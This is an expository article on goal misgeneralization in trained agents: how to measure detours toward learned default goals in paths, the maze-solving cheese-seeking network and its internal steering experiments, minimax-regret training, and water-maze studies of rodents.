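# Detours toward familiar training goals: what an agent's path reveals

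## Commanded goals, learned defaults and how to measure a path

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, such as a program steering a character through a maze or the controller of a robot arm. Many agents can do several jobs, so each run, or episode, comes with a commanded goal that indicates which job to do. A program may receive a code for "collect wood", and a robot may receive the sentence "put the bowl on the stove". Animals and people in laboratories also receive commanded goals through instructions or cues.

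Training can also give an agent a learned default, a habit of going to one place or doing one thing whatever the command. When the command and the default conflict, the agent sometimes simply follows the default. But it may also start toward the default, pause, turn around and still finish where it should. A score that counts only arrivals records this as an ordinary success. The path, which is the ordered record of the agent's states and actions in the episode, also includes the detour, the part that served the default rather than the command.

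### Training an agent to take a goal as input

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and collects reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps a state $s$ to an action $a$, to increase the reward. With a single fixed reward, the policy doesn't need the goal as an input. Goal conditioning adds the goal $g$ as an input, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and the same state can lead to different actions under different goals.

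Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, set out the standard procedure. Each training episode begins with a random starting state and a goal drawn evenly from a set $\mathcal{G}$. The agent acts with that goal in its input and earns a reward $R(s,g)$ that depends on it. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the average of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, g)$$

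over all the goals in the set, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They call running the agent with $g$ as its input "commanding" that goal.

Early in training, an agent rarely reaches the goal it is given, so it rarely sees a useful reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced the usual remedy, which is to replace the goal of a failed episode with one the agent did reach and learn from the episode as a success. This works because changing the goal changes only the reward, not how the world responds to actions. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist and so also teaches the way there. Their method updates the policy for every goal at once, with as many as 512 goals in a survival game. With that much variety, a policy that ignored the goal $g$ would do badly, since two episodes can begin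 in similar places and need opposite first moves.

Robot arms more often learn by imitation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is trained largely to predict what a human demonstrator did. The structure is the same, with an instruction $\ell$ in place of $g$ and an image $v$ in place of the state.

### Where a default comes from

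A policy that scores well in training may have learned any goal that fits the training episodes, and often several do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave an early general account of the resulting problem. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model in a new setting keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits a different goal instead. This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not exclusively, so its behavior fell somewhere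 between the intended goal and a goal of collecting only shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a spatial version in agents that ran to where a coin or a piece of cheese had always been during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stated as a lemma that training in an environment that does not separate two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Whether it does so in a given case depends on what is easy for the learning algorithm to learn.

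None of those agents had a command to disobey, because the goal was implicit in the reward. With an explicit command the ambiguity takes a sharper form, which Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, write as a bound:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing only the image, and $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ is how much the action reveals about the instruction once the image is known. The bound holds because an action cannot reveal more about the instruction than was still unknown. If one kitchen scene came with ten equally common instructions, $H(\ell \mid v)$ would be $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, and the action could reveal up to that much about the instruction. If every scene came with a single instruction, both quantities would be zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction could fit the data as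 well as one that uses it. *APT* (2026) extends this to the cases in between by showing that if the remaining uncertainty is at most $\epsilon$, the best policy without access to the instruction has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy with it. *APT* then argues that training drifts toward the instruction-blind policy because it is simpler, which is plausible but not proved by the inequality.

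Lian and colleagues tested how often a robot policy succeeded without instructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the Object suite, where each scene has one task, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share the same scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what a policy would get by always doing the same task. With instructions, the success rates were 98.8% on Object and 97.4% on Goal.

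A policy can do without the command in some scenes, and it may ignore the command there even if it was trained with one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, kept the scene fixed and swapped the instruction for that of another task. A VLA called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of Goal episodes but in only 0 to 1% of Object episodes, where it nearly always did the scene's usual task instead. When they gave it gibberish in the Goal scene, it fell back on one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. This suggests that researchers can find an agent's default before testing for detours by removing the command and watching what the agent does.

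Their other results count against treating the bound as a law of behavior. A second VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, did the instructed task in 28% of the swapped Object episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. They also tried to create a default by adding a colored square that identified the task to every training image, but the policy still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a control trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the model already having a working language pathway, so it didn't need the square during training. Redundant commands therefore allow a default to form, but whether one does depends on something else. In the 42% of episodes where $\pi_{0.5}$ did neither task, the arm may have gone for one object and then the other, or simply fumbled. Success rates don't show which, but the paths might.

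A default can also outlast the training that created it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one colored shape and then, in a second stage of equal length, a different one. Features of the first object still attracted the agents afterwards, including features that the second object lacked. Their test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. This measure is more detailed than a success rate, but it gives the same result whether an agent walks straight to one object or first goes nearly all the way to the other.

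Definitions of goal misgeneralization can also miss detours. Shah and colleagues judge which goal the behavior fits by how well the agent performs the task. Under their definition, an agent that turns back in time and performs well enough has not misgeneralized. Navigation research even excludes earlier positions on purpose. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that an agent signal when it has finished and that evaluators judge its position at that moment. This prevents an agent from getting credit for stumbling across the goal, but it also discards any visit to the wrong place on the way.

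### Measuring one path in a corridor

An agent starts at square 0 of a straight corridor, with squares numbered positively to the east and negatively to the west. The commanded goal $g$ is at $-5$. In training the goal was usually at $+6$, so that square is the habitual goal location, $h$. The agent walks 3 steps east, then 8 steps west, and stops at $-5$. It has succeeded, and its final distance from the goal is zero.

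The path is a sequence of positions $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, here with $T = 11$, and $d(x,y)$ is the length of the shortest walkable route between points $x$ and $y$. Anderson and colleagues recommend this distance over straight-line distance because a goal just behind a wall may be a long walk away.

**Initial heading error** is the angle between the first movement and the direction of the goal:

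$$\theta_g = \angle\,(x_k - x_0,\; g - x_0),$$

where $k$ marks the end of whatever counts as the first movement. Cooke, O'Leary and colleagues (2020), in *Pathfinder*, a program for analyzing the swimming paths of mice, average the error over the first second of a trial. In a maze, the first leg of the shortest route is a better reference than the straight line to $g$. The corridor agent has $\theta_g = 180°$, the largest error possible. It helps to compute $\theta_h$ as well, which here is $0°$: the agent did not merely start badly, it started toward the default. If the two goals lie in nearly the same direction, the initial heading cannot separate them and there is no point in reporting it.

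**Visits to the habitual goal location** count how often the agent comes within a radius $r$ of $h$ from outside:

$$N_h = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x_t,h) \le r \ \text{ and } \ d(x_{t-1},h) > r\right].$$

The idea adapts a standard navigation score, oracle success, by replacing the new goal with the old one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines oracle success as coming within a set distance of the goal at any step, even if the agent then leaves. The survey gives 3 meters as typical, whereas Anderson and colleagues suggest twice the agent's body width, which is 0.4 meters for one of their simulated agents. The choice of radius can change the result. The corridor agent never gets closer than 3 squares to $h$, so it makes one visit with $r = 3$ but none with $r = 0$.

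**Path efficiency** compares the shortest route, of length $L = d(x_0,g)$, with the length $P$ of the path the agent took:

$$E = \frac{L}{\max(P, L)} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45.$$

The maximum in the denominator only stops the score from exceeding 1. Navigation papers usually report SPL, the average of $E$ over episodes with every failure counted as zero. SPL is a poor fit for detours because it combines failures with long routes. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, an agent that takes the perfect route half the time and fails otherwise has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds by a route twice as long as necessary. To measure detours, one needs $E$ for the successful episodes alone. $E$ also does not show which way the extra steps went, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that it does not penalize pausing or pivoting on the spot.

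**Hesitation** therefore needs a count of its own, of steps that bring the agent closer to neither goal:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x_t,g) \ge d(x_{t-1},g) \ \text{ and } \ d(x_t,h) \ge d(x_{t-1},h)\right].$$

For the corridor agent, $W = 0$ because every step takes it nearer to one goal or the other. The count therefore misses back-and-forth movement between the two. Studies of rats and people detect such movement by tracking orientation. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* adds up the absolute changes in a rat's direction of movement at a choice point, and *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* reports the share of a trial that a person spends looking around while nearly stationary.

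For an artificial agent there is another option, the entropy of its action choice at a given position:

$$H(x) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, g)\, \log_2 \pi(a \mid x, g).$$

The entropy of the agent's choice is 1 bit for an even split between east and west, about 0.47 bits for a 90 to 10 split, and 0 for a certain choice. A single path isn't enough to measure it; that requires access to the policy's action probabilities or many runs from the same square. High entropy can be harmless, because in an open room going north then west may be just as good as going west then north.

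Neither version shows by itself that a habit is at work. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found that people pause longer and rotate farther when an offer is close to the limit of what they will accept, so a hard choice is enough to produce these movements, even without an old goal. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* treats such movements as related to deliberation but not necessarily the same thing.

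**Late correction** is the turn from default to command after movement has begun. Say that a step serves only the default if it reduces the distance to $h$ and does not reduce the distance to $g$. The time of the last correction is then

$$\tau = \max\{\,t : \text{step } t \text{ serves only the default, and the next move reduces } d(\cdot,g)\,\},$$

with any pauses in between left out. The corridor agent makes one correction, at $\tau = 3$, a little over a quarter of the way through the episode.

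Two other agents in the same corridor show why one number is not enough to measure a path. Each also takes 11 time steps and ends at the commanded goal.

| Path | Initial heading error | Visits to default ($r=0$) | Path efficiency | Steps without progress | Last correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 east, 8 west | 180° | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | step 3 |
| waits 6 steps, then 5 west | 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 6 | none |
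| 4 west, 3 east, 4 west | 0° | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | step 7 |

The agent that waits has a perfect efficiency score. The one that almost arrives and then backs off has the same efficiency as the original agent, although its path is quite different. Cooke and colleagues also use a measure that separates paths of equal length. It adds up the agent's distance to the goal at every moment and subtracts the total for an ideal path. The result is 39 for the agent that starts out east and 15 for the one that starts out west, because the first spends much more of its time far from the goal.

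### What to compare a path with

Suppose now that the corridor has a second commanded goal, at $+9$. The shortest way there runs straight over the old goal at $+6$. An agent that takes it scores one visit to the default, and it has made no detour at all. The extra distance that a visit must cost is

$$\Delta = d(x_0,h) + d(h,g) - d(x_0,g).$$

$\Delta$ is $6 + 3 - 9 = 0$ for the goal at $+9$ and $6 + 11 - 5 = 12$ for the goal at $-5$. We can learn much from a visit only when $\Delta$ is well above zero.

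Paths that pass near an old goal can also be misclassified. Cooke and colleagues found that when a mouse swam past the old platform's position and quickly on to the new one, their program wrongly classed the swim as an indirect search for the old position, and they dropped that category from the analysis. To detect a direct swim to the old position, they also had to cut the trial off on arrival there, since any later movement would make the path less straight. Paths to the current goal need a similar cutoff. *Assessment of spatial learning and memory in the Barnes maze task* reports that rodents that know where the escape hole is often put their heads in to confirm it is there, then resume exploring. Measuring only up to the first encounter avoids counting this later exploration as a detour.

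Even a visit that requires a detour may be an accident, so visits to the default should be compared with visits to a control location that is equally far from the start and equally easy to reach, but where the goal never was. In *An Evaluation of Spatial Information Processing in Aged Rats*, Rapp, Rosenberg and Gallagher (1987) trained rats to find a platform hidden under cloudy water, then removed it and counted how often each rat crossed the old site during a 90-second swim. They also counted crossings of three equal areas elsewhere in the tank. These were the platform sites of other rats, so a general preference for one part of the tank could not explain the results. Rats of all ages crossed their own site more often than the others. They also crossed the two neighboring sites more than the opposite one, so a control should be well away from the default. The straight corridor has no good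 control, since everything lies either toward the default or toward the commanded goal. A side passage running north from the start would supply one. Langosco and colleagues used a related baseline in their coin game, estimating how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it anyway.

Trials in which command and default coincide show how much an agent wanders and hesitates without any conflict between the two. If it typically wastes two steps on the way to $+6$ when told to go to $+6$, then two wasted steps on the way to $-5$ are unremarkable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this comparison for whole episodes. Its agents did well in nearly all settings on levels where the intended goal and the proxy agreed, so plain incompetence could not explain low scores where the two differed. When comparing paths, the distances should also match. *ObjectNav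 Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing efficiency across routes of very different length. One step the wrong way and back lowers efficiency to 0.71 on a 5-step route, but only to 0.91 on a 20-step one.

The remaining comparison is with agents that never trained on the default, because any agent might drift east if, for example, the corridor is brighter at that end. Brown and Young's design comes close to what is needed, since many of their agents share a second training stage and differ only in the first. An agent whose first stage used an unrelated object is a better control than one with no first stage, which has had only half as much training. Lack of practice could also be mistaken for a pull toward the default. An agent that has seldom gone west may be clumsy at it without being drawn east, but it should then stray into the northern passage about as often as toward the default.

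Suppose the eleven-step path passes these tests: the agent strays east and not north, it does so only when the command points west, and agents without the eastern training do not. The learned default evidently contributes to the detour, but more than one explanation still fits. Both goals may have influenced every step, with the stronger one changing at the third square. If so, the action probabilities should be mixed near the turn, and the agent should go farther when the old goal is closer. Or the agent may have chosen the wrong goal at the start and followed it with full confidence until something it saw reversed the choice, so that only one goal was active at a time. Or training may have left no goal in the east, only a habit of starting with a few steps to the right. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it attributes a goal wherever the behavior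 fits one, regardless of what happens inside the agent. One can calculate how probable the eleven steps are under each goal, but a movement habit could produce the same steps. For any detour, in a maze, a pool or a robot's workspace, the question is therefore whether two goals competed, the agent followed through on one wrong choice, or the path had nothing to do with goals.

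## A maze agent that chooses between the cheese and the old corner

A small neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes is an unusually clear example of a learned default, because its old goal is a place. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the network to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. In tests it could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the empty top-right corner.

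The agent is given no command and sees only an image of the maze with the cheese in it. Training rewarded it for reaching the cheese, so the cheese plays the role that a commanded goal plays in other experiments. But an agent that walks past the cheese may never have learned that the reward depended on reaching it.

### A default can be a place or a direction

Watching what an agent does when it reaches a place can show whether its goal is that place or the direction it was travelling. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a side-scrolling game, on levels where a coin always stood against the wall at the right-hand end. They then made that wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

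The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so the actor, oddly, walked away from the states its critic rated highest. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate at any stage of a level. A single training run had left two different defaults in one system, though they didn't compete as goals within an episode, because only the actor picks the moves. "Go to where the coin was" was a poor description of the actor's default.

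How strongly the agent defaulted to the corner depended on how widely the cheese's position had varied in training. When the cheese was always on the corner square, the agent went there and ignored cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese placed within a larger block of squares at the corner did better in fully random mazes, but they still used location as a guide until the block was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied mainly the network trained with the 5×5 block. It has 3.5 million parameters, takes in a 64×64-pixel image, and moves the mouse one square up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

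### What predicts the choice at the fork

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. From the start at the bottom left, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first, then split once, at the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and we can't tell whether a mouse that collects the cheese was heading for the cheese or the corner.

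Peli and Alex, two members of the team, reported the statistics in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that had a decision square. According to the paper, the team also discarded mazes with the cheese in the training block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. They then tested how much better a prediction based on a single distance would do, fitting it on 80% of the runs and checking it on the rest.

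| Distance used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 block, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, walking | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 block, walking | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, walking | 73.2% |
| *Always guessing "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese to bottom-left of the game grid, straight line | 71.3% |
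| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to top-right square, walking | 70.9% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 block, walking | 70.8% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 block, straight line | 70.8% |

The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when any of the six distances that helped predict the outcome was shorter. The distance from the fork to the corner did not help by itself.

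Three of these distances together did better. Write $e_{ck}$ for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, $n_c$ for the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and $e_c$ for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The model is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-(b_0 + b_1 e_{ck} + b_2 n_c + b_3 e_c)\right]},$$

in which a negative coefficient means that a greater distance makes the cheese less likely. All three coefficients came out negative, and the predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues conclude that the goal the network pursues depends on its surroundings and is not a random pick. That seems right as far as it goes, but 17.6% of the predictions were still wrong. The agent draws its moves at random from its action probabilities, and with one run per maze nobody can say how much of that remainder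 is chance.

### Which distances matter

Cheese that is a long walk from the fork is usually also far from it in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. When predictors overlap this much, a regression can move weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy, and even the sign of a coefficient may mislead. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger the overlap makes a coefficient's variance. Values above 4 are a warning. In the model with three distances, the factor is 1.05 for the distance from cheese to corner, but about 4.6 for both distances from fork to cheese. With all six useful distances in one regression, it reaches about 108 for the straight-line distances to the corner and to its block, because those two distances are nearly equal.

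Peli and Alex describe their way around this as not fully rigorous. They kept the distances that predicted the outcome on their own and whose coefficients kept the same sign when they added or removed other distances from the regression. Only the three distances in the model met both conditions. In 200 regressions on random subsets of the distances, the coefficients for the two distances from fork to cheese never changed sign. The forum post reports a few sign changes for the distance from cheese to corner, whereas the paper reports none.

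Leaving out the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Accuracy fell only to 81.9% without the walking distance to the cheese and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance to the cheese, as one would expect if these two distances can substitute for each other.

Evidence from outside the regressions also supports an effect of walking distance. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, the mouse became far less likely to head toward it. Comparable edits to the straight-line distance from fork to cheese are harder to make and gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping that distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy.

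Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression on 13 networks, trained with blocks from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The distance from cheese to corner and the walking distance to the cheese had negative coefficients in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The first two effects therefore look reliable, but it is unclear whether the third is real.

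### From the first move to the whole maze

All these regressions predict whether the mouse ends up at the cheese, which is a poor measure of its preference at the fork. Suppose a mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.98 at every square and never recovers from a mistake. It will reach cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time and cheese 30 steps away only 55% of the time, even though its preference is the same. Peli and Alex therefore judged their edited mazes by the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square was toward the cheese. They suspect that this measure would also have shown the effect of straight-line distance more clearly in the regressions, but collecting it for thousands of mazes was too much work.

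A record of whether the mouse reached the cheese also omits any detour into the corner branch. Nor do all failures end at the corner, since the mouse sometimes stops at neither place.

The first-move probability fixes much of this, but it describes only one square. To see the rest of the maze, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every free square in turn, recorded the action probabilities, and drew an arrow with the components

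$$\big(\pi(\text{right}) - \pi(\text{left}),\ \ \pi(\text{up}) - \pi(\text{down})\big).$$

A short arrow means that opposite moves nearly cancel or that the mouse will probably stay put. In a typical plot, the arrows near the cheese lead to it, and elsewhere they follow a route toward the top right that stops short of the corner. Such plots are relevant to whether the agent keeps the same priorities throughout a maze or changes them depending on its position. Peli and Alex point out that data from the fork cannot settle this question.

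### Several tendencies or one utility function

The simplest account with a single utility function gives the cheese a fixed value $V_c$ and the corner a fixed value $V_k$, and discounts each by a factor $\gamma$ for every step it takes to get there. With $n_k$ for the number of steps from the fork to the corner, and choices in proportion to the discounted values, the odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{P(\text{corner})} = \log\frac{V_c}{V_k} + (n_k - n_c)\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

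The formula uses only walking distances. It explains why the mouse is less likely to go to the cheese when the walk there is longer. But it can't explain any effect of straight-line distance, and the strongest influence in the data is the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. Peli and Alex conclude that this rules out such simple utility functions.

The researchers lean toward shard theory, which holds that training leaves a network with several separate tendencies, each with more influence in situations that resemble those where it earned reward. In training, the cheese was always close to the corner and, by the time the mouse reached the fork, usually close to the mouse as well. The mouse should therefore be more likely to go for the cheese in a new maze when the cheese is close to either one. An effect of straight-line distance also fits this account, since a maze can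 resemble the training mazes in how near things look, regardless of where the walls are. But the account is loose enough to have fitted many other combinations of distances. Its proponents also expected that a mouse closer to the corner would be more likely to go for the cheese, and this effect did not appear.

The utility account can also be repaired. Peli and Alex sketch a mouse that gains value on every turn. It gains more the closer it is to the top right, plus a constant amount on each turn it shares a square with the cheese. The mouse discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game, so it values cheese near the corner more because it expects to keep collecting value there. Peli and Alex doubt that models like this would hold up under detailed testing, but they think the models should be tested fairly.

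If the repair works, it accounts for the effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner. It does not obviously account for the effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, so much of the case against a single utility function rests on that effect, which has the least support of the three. Even if the effect is real, it need not mean that the agent has separate tendencies. A network that can't work out the exact length of a walk could use the straight-line distance as an estimate, and it would be a good one, since the two have a correlation of 0.886.

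A result that Peli and Alex set aside may also be evidence for discounting. When they added the walking distance from cheese to corner as a fourth predictor, accuracy rose to 84.1% and the new coefficient was positive, so a longer distance went with a higher chance of choosing the cheese. They distrusted this because the same distance has a negative coefficient when used alone. But in a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square, so its length is $n_c + n_k$. With $n_c$ already in the regression, a positive coefficient on the sum means that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision square, as the discounting formula predicts. The sign proves little because the predictors are so closely related, but discounting is a natural explanation for it.

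The two accounts also make different predictions about whether the mouse will turn back after it heads for the corner. Under the discounting formula, each step into the corner branch reduces $n_k$ by one and increases $n_c$ by one, so the odds of choosing the cheese fall. The mouse should not turn back, apart from an occasional stray move. If straight-line closeness to the cheese attracts the mouse independently of path length, the mouse might well turn back, because the corner branch can run right past the cheese on the other side of a wall. If turns toward the cheese cluster at such squares, that would favor competing tendencies, while an absence of such turns would favor discounting. Both accounts predict arrows that lead to the cheese near the cheese and to the corner elsewhere, so that pattern can't distinguish them. The regressions can't either, because they use only one outcome per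 maze and don't count turns.

One commenter on the forum post thought the whole dispute depended on the agent being weak. In this view, odd mixtures of distances matter only while the mouse often misses the cheese, and a stronger learner or a slightly better training process would produce a plain cheese-finder. The commenter offered even odds that DreamerV3, a more sophisticated learning algorithm, would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. The team replied that network size is not the limitation, because the network already reaches the cheese in nearly every training episode, as does a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even the network trained with a 15×15 block, which covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the top right. Another commenter suspected the simplicity of the training task rather than the size of the network. That seems the better objection,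 because when heading for the corner nearly always works, training puts little pressure on an agent to learn anything more careful.

### Inside the network

The network processes its image in layers, each made up of channels, which are grids of values called activations. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16×16 activations each. Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 of these channels had high values around the position of the cheese. To test whether they guide the mouse, the researchers replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's actions mainly, though not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's location.

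The researchers could also redirect the mouse without any cheese. Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a target,

$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

which makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes of 13×13 squares the average score was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. The score is not an arrival rate. A mouse that takes the right step with probability 0.695 follows a ten-step route without error less than 3% of the time, though it may stray and still arrive. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach,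 so the default still affected the redirected mouse.

The team built a "top-right vector" by subtracting the network's activations for an ordinary maze from those for a copy whose open squares reached farther up. Adding this vector to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. They also built a "cheese vector" from the difference between activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse less likely to seek the cheese. Both changes worked when applied together. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to head for the corner.

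The experiment shows that researchers can independently alter how the network represents the cheese and the corner, but not how the network weighs them. Separate tendencies toward the two goals would explain this result, but so could a single utility function. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a mouse with a single utility function would also go to the corner if it saw no cheese.

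Closer to the output, some channels indicate a direction rather than a place. A high total in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer pushes the mouse up. When the cheese lies in the training block and the total is high at the fork, the way to the cheese almost always leads up. When the cheese lies elsewhere, a high total often matches the route to the corner instead, and the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting the channel to zero increased how often the mouse reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore helps to cause the error, but weakening any habit of going up would help when the cheese is at the bottom right. As with the permeable wall in CoinRun, an apparent attraction to a place may partly be a preference for a direction.

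### Training mazes and training histories

Work from 2025 bears on the commenter's claim that better training would remove the corner habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a similar game in which the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner and lies anywhere in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. Ordinary training maximizes the average return. If returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that gets only within $\varepsilon$ of the best average may settle on that policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. Minimax regret training replaces the average with a worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best possible return,

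$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and an adversary keeps choosing levels where the shortfall is large. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it meets more and more of those levels until it learns to look for the cheese. In theory, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels.

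Ordinary training produced the corner habit unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods avoided the habit when that share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The agents had the same architecture under every method, so this supports the commenter's view on training and the team's view on network size.

The study reports average returns, and heatmaps of the return for 122 cheese positions in one maze, but it doesn't measure paths. Some of the heatmaps show blind spots where an otherwise good agent fails. Detours barely change the return. At the study's discount factor of 0.999, twenty wasted steps lower it by about 2%. The closest thing to path data is a separate score for whether the mouse ever reached the corner. Collecting the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse that reached both must have reached the corner first. Counting the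 episodes where it reached both, in mazes where the corner is out of the way, would measure detours directly, but the study publishes the average return and the average corner score separately.

Brown and Young studied where such pulls come from and whether they are consistent with one another. They trained 108 agents with different histories, first on one colored shape and then on another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a single score per agent and used the difference between two scores to predict the choice. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the favored object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

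They also modeled how these values form. In their model an object's value is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where $\phi$ lists its color and shape, $w$ holds ten learned weights, and $S$ describes how readily the network picks up each feature. Training on a new goal with features $\phi$ and current value $v$ changes the weights approximately to

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi,$$

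where $1/\tau$ is the value at which learning levels off. The change runs only in the direction set by the new goal. If the old goal's features have little overlap with that direction, nothing pushes their value back down, and the old attraction persists. With distractor objects added in some training runs, for 298 agents in all, the model's average prediction error was 0.151, against 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage and 0.368 for uniform guesses. A version that knew every stage but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153.

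These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute about the maze mouse. A single utility function would give each object one score, but in the model that score is a sum of attractions to separate features, some of them left over from an earlier goal. The scores don't reflect distance, on which the two accounts differ, or the agent's route. An episode that runs out after 200 steps counts as "neither", whether the agent walked back and forth between the two objects or got stuck against a wall.

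## Mice searching for a platform that has moved

Several common path measures, including initial heading error and crossings of an old goal, come from research with the water maze. Richard Morris developed this memory test for rats and mice at the University of St Andrews in the early 1980s, according to Scholarpedia's *Morris water maze*. An experimenter puts the animal into a round pool of cloudy water, and it swims until it finds a small platform hidden just below the surface. To find the platform again, the animal has to remember where it lies relative to posters, furniture and other landmarks in the room. The starting point usually varies, so a memorized series of turns won't work.

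After several days of training, most animals swim nearly straight to the platform. In a probe trial, the experimenter removes the platform and records where the animal searches. In the reversal phase, the experimenter moves the platform, usually to the opposite side of the pool, and changes nothing else. The animal now needs to go to the new site, but the old site is still its habitual goal location.

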